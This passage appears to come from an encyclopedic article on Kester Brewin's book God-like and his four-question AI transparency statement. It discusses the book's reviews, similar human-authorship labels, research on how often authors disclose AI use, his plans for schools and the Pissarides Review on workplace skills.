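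The word "survive" fits the atomic bomb best. By starting the modern part of the story at Trinity, the description puts AI next to an earlier invention that its makers could not take back. The comparison works up to a point. In both cases scientists pursued something for reasons they thought good, and some were alarmed by their success. Nobody can remove the knowledge of either from the world, so the remaining choice is how to live with it.

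But people have lived alongside the bomb by limiting it to a few states. The materials are scarce and hard to make, inspectors can look for them, and governments can usually agree on what would count as using the bomb. AI models are easy to copy, and millions of people use them for homework and office emails, so a rule that suited warheads would be absurd for most of these uses. The bomb also does nothing until somebody sets it off, whereas a company may give an AI system a goal and let it choose the steps. Brewin's comparison therefore works better as an argument for taking AI seriously than as a guide to what to do about it.

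Brewin sets out his fears and hopes for AI in the last chapter, according to Davide, another reviewer on Goodreads, who estimates that it takes up about a quarter of the book, which would be some 50 pages. Davide says the chapter also discusses how to govern AI, using the old comparison with a helmsman. The word "cybernetics" comes from the Greek for a person who steers a ship, and "govern" reached English from the same root through Latin. The comparison suits regulation quite well, because a helmsman keeps watching the sea and correcting the course instead of planning every movement of the rudder before leaving harbour. On this view, a government could avoid both banning AI and leaving it alone, and change its rules as the effects became clearer. Davide does not mention any particular law or regulator that Brewin favours.

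The image also depends on the ship responding to the wheel. Alignment researchers study this problem in AI, because a system may learn to pursue something slightly different from what its makers intended without anyone noticing. If that happens, even wise regulators and a well-informed public could agree on a course and be unable to hold it. Hogarth made the problem central to his essay. The descriptions and reviews of *God-like* mention displaced workers, false hopes and the effect of technology on communities, but not alignment. Brewin may touch on it in the book, but his argument does not seem to depend on it. A history of human desires can explain why people want to hand decisions to a machine, but it could not settle whether the machine can be trusted with them, because that depends on how the machine works.

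The book ends with Brewin's other proposal, which Fuller describes as a call to community "without an addiction to nostalgia or an allergy to the sacred". Fuller also thinks the book shows that public life is so given over to markets that it is starved of symbols, and that theology is needed outside organised religion. In practice this might mean that people need somewhere to decide together what technology is for, and that religious traditions have some experience of such places. This is plausible, and Brewin helped to run one such place, Vaux, for seven years. But Vaux was a small group of friends and volunteers with no power over anyone else, and the firms that build AI are very unlikely to ask such a group for permission.

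### From the church to the machine

Brewin's move to AI appears to continue his earlier work. He linked digital technology to religion in his 2017 TEDx talk, well before ChatGPT, and his broad definition of gods could include machines. He also continued to discuss AI in religious settings. According to the notes for Whitaker's *TNE Talks*, an interview for people rethinking their evangelical faith, he and Whitaker discussed how theology can help people use new technologies wisely.

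Readers have to infer any other links. The most tempting is with *After Magic*, in which the hero becomes fully human by giving up his powers. Prospero does this when he promises to drown his book while he is still winning. The argument also fits Faustus, one of Brewin's new examples, who offers to burn his book only when it is too late. If Brewin still held the argument in its strong form, he ought to tell people to give up AI, but he tells them to live alongside it. Either he had become less demanding since 2013, or he thinks a whole society cannot renounce a technology as one magician can.

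In *The Complex Christ*, Brewin wanted churches to organise themselves as ant colonies do, but twenty years later, if Davide's summary is right, he wanted a helmsman. Both ideas depend on feedback, but an ant colony has no one steering it. The pirates he wrote about, who elected their officers, suggest a possible compromise, though Brewin might not accept this reading.

### Reception

*God-like* seems to have had little or no attention from newspaper reviewers, which is common for a book from a tiny imprint. Brewin promoted it mainly on podcasts, some of them about technology or current affairs. In the Somewhere on Earth episode *Is crypto currency supporting terrorism?*, he and the presenter Gareth Mitchell discussed whether people had finally built a machine more intelligent than themselves. He also gave War Machine an interview lasting more than an hour, and the podcast's notes quote Fuller's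 praise of the book as radical theology.

His longest engagement was with Fuller's own programme. In June 2024 he opened Homebrewed Christianity's *Process This* (2024), a series on AI, with an episode that covered the workforce, the role of films and myths, and how societies had changed their views on slavery. The last topic is connected to AI because the word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour. Brewin then co-hosted interviews in the series. Lord Clement-Jones, a former chair of the House of Lords committee on AI, discussed regulation. The philosopher John Caputo, who had worked with Brewin on the Greenbelt sessions of 2013, discussed angels, ghosts and AI. The series also included Anne Foerst, a computer scientist and theologian who had worked on robots with bodies at MIT. Many listeners would already have known Brewin from an earlier Homebrewed Christianity appearance,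 in which he talked about *Mutiny!* with Peter Rollins.

The praise printed with *God-like* is not very independent. Christopher Pissarides calls the book "beautifully written". The e-book edition identifies him as a Nobel laureate and leader of a review into the future of work, but does not mention that he co-founded the institute that employs Brewin. He may well have liked the book, but a buyer would want to know about the connection. He also says that people have already built machines "with higher intelligence", which was a bold claim in early 2024. Fuller, a friend of Brewin, calls the book the most compelling work of radical theology he has read. A third endorsement, "a must-read", is from ChatGPT, and Brewin presumably included it as a joke, since ChatGPT will praise almost any book if asked.

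Ordinary readers on Goodreads were friendly but less excited. Of 40 ratings, 25 were four or five stars and seven were one or two, for an average of about 3.6. The few who wrote reviews all liked the book, although one found it "dense in parts". DeLay's review, from April 2024, is the most useful because he describes himself as sceptical of the excitement about AI and still thought Brewin was measured about what it could and could not do at the time. He had also recommended the book to relatives who were interested in AI but hardly ever read theology or philosophy.

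## His proposals on AI in writing, schools and work

*God-like* begins with what Brewin calls an AI transparency statement, a short account of how he had and had not used AI in writing the book. About five weeks after publishing it, he recommended the same questions about AI use to schools. He has also written about how AI could save teachers time and what graduates should learn for a job market that AI is changing.

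### Four questions for a writer

Brewin lists the questions in *A 4-point plan for transparent AI use in schools* (2024), an article for Tes. In slightly shortened form, they are:

1. Did AI generate any of the text, and if so, did someone then edit it?
2. Did AI suggest any of the text, for example by supplying an outline or drafting the next paragraph from the previous ones?
3. Did AI "improve" any of the text, as when the editing program Grammarly offers to reorder words to make them clearer?
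4. Did AI proofread the text, and if so, did a person decide on each correction or accept them all automatically?

For *God-like* he answered no to the first three and yes to the fourth, adding that he had decided on every spelling suggestion himself.

His argument is about trust. Brewin thinks people hide their use of AI because others regard it as "a bit of a hack", and that readers have become cynical about where any text comes from. A writer who says nothing about AI may therefore be suspected of using it even if they didn't. An experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) on summaries of research papers, described in Mohapatra and Pruthi's *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), offers some support. Readers who saw no disclosure speculated about who had written the summary instead of judging its quality, while a disclosure settled their doubts and raised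 their trust. But they rated summaries labelled as entirely AI-written lowest for both quality and trust. Disclosure therefore most helps writers who, like Brewin, have little to disclose, and heavy users of AI have a reason to keep quiet.

### Trying the questions on three texts

*God-like* is an easy case, but a strict reader could still object to Brewin's answers because ChatGPT generated a few of the words printed with the book, in a joke endorsement. Nobody would mistake the joke for a real endorsement, but the questions don't specify which parts of a book they cover or how much AI text counts. They also don't cover research. An author could have a chatbot find and summarise every source, then write up the results in his own words and truthfully give the same four answers. Nothing suggests that Brewin did this, but his statement couldn't rule it out.

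A harder case is "Ghosts", an essay by the American writer Vauhini Vara about her sister's death. The Believer's page on her work, *Vauhini Vara*, dates it to August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Nine times, Vara wrote an opening and let GPT-3, an earlier language model, continue it. She printed her own sentences in bold. She and her editor added paragraph breaks and shortened a few of the stories, but otherwise left the machine's text alone.

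Vara would answer yes to the first question, with light editing. She would also answer yes to the second, because drafting the next paragraph from earlier text is Brewin's own example of a suggestion. She would answer no to the last two. A reader would learn less from these answers than from the bold type, and would not learn the reason for using AI. In De-Canon's *Artist Profile*, Vara explains that anything she published with AI had to be partly about what it means for AI to be able to write.

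Suppose a 15-year-old has to write an essay on the causes of the First World War. She asks ChatGPT for an outline, writes the essay herself, lets Grammarly rearrange some clumsy sentences and accepts all the spelling corrections. Her answers are no, yes, yes and yes. These answers are useful to her teacher. If the homework was meant to give her practice in building an argument, she has skipped the main exercise, but if it was meant to test what she knows about 1914, the outline matters much less. She might also have asked ChatGPT to explain the alliances between the powers. None of the questions would reveal this, although it could be her best use of the program or the source of her worst mistake.

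The third and fourth questions overlap too. Changing "recieve" to "receive" is clearly proofreading, and reordering a paragraph is clearly improvement, but splitting an overlong sentence could be either. Grammarly offers all three kinds of change, and a pupil clicking through them is unlikely to keep track of which they accept.

### Uptake

CAST, a British charity that helps other charities with digital technology, has adopted the idea and ends its articles with an AI transparency statement. In *Experimenting and being transparent with AI*, Campana (2024) quotes a passage that credits Brewin with originating it. CAST says the statement helps in conversations with partners and keeps its staff mindful of their own AI use. Readers can't check the answers, but filling in the form still makes writers think about what they did.

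Marco Campana, who runs a Canadian website called Knowledge Mobilization for Settlement, extended the questions from text to images, video and other content. In his version, uploading a picture and asking for it in another style counts as improvement. He added a statement to the same post declaring that AI had made an image.

Campana did not add a question about research. A fifth question could ask whether AI had found or summarised any of the sources, but it would be hard to answer well. Avi Staiman, who runs a language-services company for academics, asks in *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2026) whether researchers must now declare that they used Google Scholar Labs but not ordinary Google Scholar. AI is also built into the office software that universities use, so some writers may not know they have used it.

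### Labels for human writing

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a simpler label, Human Authored, which its members could put on their books. In 2026 it opened the label to anyone with a book published in the United States, charging non-members $10 a title. By then, according to the Guild, members had added it to thousands of books.

A book qualifies as "Human Authored" if people wrote all but a trivial amount of the text. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* allows spelling and grammar tools that work on single words, but not AI that rewrites full sentences. This puts the limit roughly between Brewin's third and fourth questions. *God-like* would probably qualify. Vara's *Searches*, which includes "Ghosts", presumably would not, although she told readers which sentences were hers.

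The Guild has had more trouble deciding how to treat AI suggestions. Its 2026 announcement says that outlining and brainstorming with AI do not disqualify a book. Its FAQ allows them "only at a very high level" and says that using AI to develop characters and plot is against the spirit of the scheme. A novelist who took her plot from a chatbot could read the announcement as letting her register the book and the FAQ as discouraging it. Brewin's second question avoids this problem because the novelist would only have to say what she had done.

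The Authors Guild also relies on authors' word, since it knows of no reliable test for AI text. But its authors must prove their identity and sign a licence, and a false claim exposes them to legal action. The Guild therefore rejects the description "honor system" and notes that publishers' contracts also depend on promises nobody checks in advance. This is fair, although someone still has to discover a false claim. A reader who found a transparency statement false could do little more than stop trusting its author.

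Britain's Society of Authors started its own version with the Guild's help in March 2026. The Australian Society of Authors' *The latest AI developments* (2026) describes a free service that lets authors register a book and put a label on its back cover. Authors sign a declaration but, according to Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*, may still use AI for spelling, brainstorming or research. Other writers make their own statements. *Don’t train your model on my novel* finds that a sizeable minority of recent books carry one on the copyright page, typically saying that the text was made without generative AI and forbidding its use to train AI.

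All these labels mark a book as human work, so none helps an author who used AI for one chapter and wants to say so. They may also cast doubt on books without them. In *Proud to be a Human Author* (2026), the novelist Graham Edwards worries that readers will suspect his unlabelled books, even though he published them before 2020. Brewin's form is better for authors who want to disclose partial use of AI, but it takes longer to read than a logo and is less useful to someone choosing between two books in a shop.

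The company Books by People tries to avoid relying on the author alone. It certifies whole publishers after examining their editorial process and analysing sample titles, and four independent British publishers signed up as founding partners (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Certification would add little if the publisher were also the author, as is probably the case with Vaux Books.

### How often authors disclose

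The best figures on disclosure come from academic publishing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that about 70 per cent had a policy on AI, nearly always one requiring authors to declare its use. Signs of AI writing grew about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. Of some 75,000 papers published since 2023 and available to search in full, 76 disclosed AI help with the writing. The disclosure rate was rising, but in early 2025 it was only 0.43 per cent. About two-thirds of the 76 papers were in journals with a policy, close to the share of journals that have one, so the policies do not seem to have made authors much more likely to disclose AI use.

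Later figures are higher but very uneven across publishers. In *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, Cokyasar (2026) estimates that 3.7 per cent of engineering articles published in 2025 disclosed AI writing help, up from none before. One publisher accounted for four in five of the disclosures. Words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", appeared about twice as often in the articles as earlier trends would predict. Word frequencies can't show how many authors used AI, so the share of those who didn't disclose it can't be calculated from them, but it was probably large.

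Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. Mohapatra and Pruthi found disclosures in 40 per cent of the papers accepted at one 2025 conference and 64 per cent of those submitted to another for 2026. Both conferences had disclosure policies, but so did most of the journals in He and Bu's study, so policies alone probably don't explain the difference. Computer scientists may be more at ease with AI and so less embarrassed to mention using it.

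Mohapatra and Pruthi also surveyed 109 computer scientists about what authors ought to disclose. The scientists cared most about AI that proposed hypotheses, helped to develop theories or generated data, and much less about AI that made a paper more readable. Brewin's statement has two questions about polishing and none about research, so it omits the uses they cared about most. People who read a cultural history may care more than scientists do about who wrote the sentences, but they also depend on the author for the facts, which a chatbot can get wrong.

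Staiman has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI and often asks them why they do not report their use of it. His evidence is anecdotal, but the reasons are believable. The main one is fear that an editor or reviewer will hold it against them. Some researchers also do not know what counts as AI use they should report. One told him that he does not declare using AI for anything he could have done himself. Brewin's questions are short and give examples, so they would help with the confusion, but they would do little about the fear.

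### AI in schools

Under Brewin's plan for schools, pupils, teachers and heads would all use the four questions. Pupils would declare how they had used AI in a piece of work. Teachers would say beforehand which uses they allowed for each task, so a school would not have to choose between banning AI and allowing any use of it. They would also declare their own use of AI in preparing lessons, and heads could use the questions to set rules for using AI in letters to parents and new policies. Brewin reports a "huge reaction" from former colleagues but does not mention any school that has tried the plan.

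He admits that the plan is "built on trust" and that pupils may lie, but replies that homework has always depended on trust. That is true, and parents wrote their children's essays long before ChatGPT, but few parents could produce a decent one in ten seconds at any hour. Pupils also have the same reason as the researchers to stay silent, since an honest "yes" may lose them marks. The most promising part of the plan is therefore the teacher's instructions, which tell honest pupils what is allowed even if nobody can catch the dishonest ones. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can plan an essay would still have to watch them do it in class.

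ASCL, a British association of school and college leaders, has since used similar labels, though there is no sign that it took the idea from Brewin. Its labels distinguish between material that AI generated, material that AI generated and a person reviewed, and human work that AI improved. They also cover images, audio and video. Anything without a label is meant to be entirely human work.

A year earlier, Brewin had been more interested in saving time. In *5 ways Microsoft's Copilot will save teachers time* (2023), he welcomed Microsoft's plan to put an AI assistant into Word, Excel and its other office programs. Copilot was not yet in schools, so he tried some of the tasks on ChatGPT. It planned a lesson on integrating vectors for 17-year-olds in five seconds, and he thought he could make the plan usable in ten minutes. He expected Copilot to write extra questions for pupils who finished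 early, turn progress data into short reports, draft letters home and take notes at meetings. According to the note under the article, he was then joining IFOW, so he must have moved there in about spring 2023.

The lesson plan is his best example because, as a mathematics teacher, he could see what was wrong with it. His example for managers is riskier. He imagines a deputy head who has missed online training from Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, and asks Copilot for seven slides on the changes to present to staff. Without the training, the deputy would struggle to notice a mistake in the slides, and so would the staff.

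Brewin told teachers to proofread AI-drafted letters carefully, and said schools would need policies on job security, data protection, safeguarding and how much data an AI system should see. He did not suggest telling parents that AI had drafted a letter. Under his 2024 plan, a school might well tell them, and a parent reading a sensitive email about a son's absences might like it less if they knew AI had drafted it. This is probably the hardest test of the plan for adults, because AI does save time and the parent would never find out unless told.

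### Skills and capabilities at work

In February 2025 Brewin wrote about graduates for Luminate, a website on graduate careers. *From skills to capabilities* (2025) presents the Pissarides Review, a three-year study of technology and work in Britain led by Christopher Pissarides, co-founder of the Institute for the Future of Work. Brewin is not a neutral reporter of the review, because the institute's final report, *The Pissarides Review into the Future of Work and Wellbeing* (2025), lists him in the review team and as one of four people who wrote its opening policy chapter.

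One part of the Review analysed tens of millions of British job advertisements from 2016 to 2022. The researchers called a skill new if employers mentioned it at least three times as often at the end of the period as at the start, and old if mentions had halved. They found 174 new skills and 437 old ones. Cybersecurity and machine learning were rising, while the web languages PHP and HTML5 were falling. Employers still asked for clear communication and problem solving, and mentions of critical thinking and creativity more than tripled.

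Brewin concludes that training graduates in one technical skill "could be misplaced", and gives HTML as his example. The Review supports his example better than his general advice. Of the IT skills that employers advertised for in 2016, 26 per cent were much less in demand six years later, so roughly three-quarters held up better. Overall demand for technical skills was growing, as he says himself, and by 2022 about a third of vacancies mentioned at least one IT skill. A graduate who learned a common programming language in 2016 probably did not waste the effort.

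A bigger problem is that nearly all the advertisements predate ChatGPT, which came out on 30 November 2022, so they cannot show how generative AI has changed what employers want. Brewin treats communication as a fairly safe skill, but it includes writing tactful letters, and in 2023 he had found ChatGPT's attempt at one "almost spot on". Employers may still want people who can talk to an upset customer, but the advertisements do not separate this skill from the kind of writing a chatbot can now do.

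The Review also grouped more than 3,900 skills into clusters, based on which ones employers ask for together. Brewin sees this as good news for applicants, because a graduate who lacks one skill in an advertisement may have another from the same cluster, and so may suit more jobs than automatic filters suggest. This is plausible when the skills are alike, as two programming languages are. But employers also list skills together because a job needs both. A hospital may want nurses who can give injections and keep accurate records, and it would not accept greater skill at one in place of the other.

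Brewin prefers to focus on "capabilities", a term from the economist Amartya Sen, rather than narrow skills. Sen judges how well people are doing partly by what they are free to do and become, not only by their income or satisfaction. Two employees with the same certificate in data analysis may have the same skill, but their capabilities differ if one can choose her training and try a new role while the other follows instructions from a screen all day. Brewin objects that a purely skills-based approach treats workers as passive recipients of training.

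The evidence on capabilities comes from a separate survey of more than 5,000 British employees, which covered stability, autonomy, attachment and achievement, among other things. In the Institute for the Future of Work's *Analysing the distribution of capabilities in the UK workforce amidst technological change* (2025), Xia, Zhou and colleagues report marked inequalities by age, ethnicity and education. A survey like this can show who has more of these freedoms, but researchers would need to follow workers over time to test the claim, made by both Brewin and the Review, that the freedoms help people cope when technology changes their jobs.

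Brewin also changes the idea slightly when he applies it to graduates. He advises them to be the sort of applicant who "displays the agency to thrive", which makes a capability sound like a personal quality to show at an interview. In the Institute for the Future of Work's report, capabilities depend heavily on opportunities that employers and governments provide. A graduate with initiative will have little chance to use it in a job where software sets every task. She might do better to ask the interviewer who chooses the training, and whether staff have any say before the firm brings in a new system.
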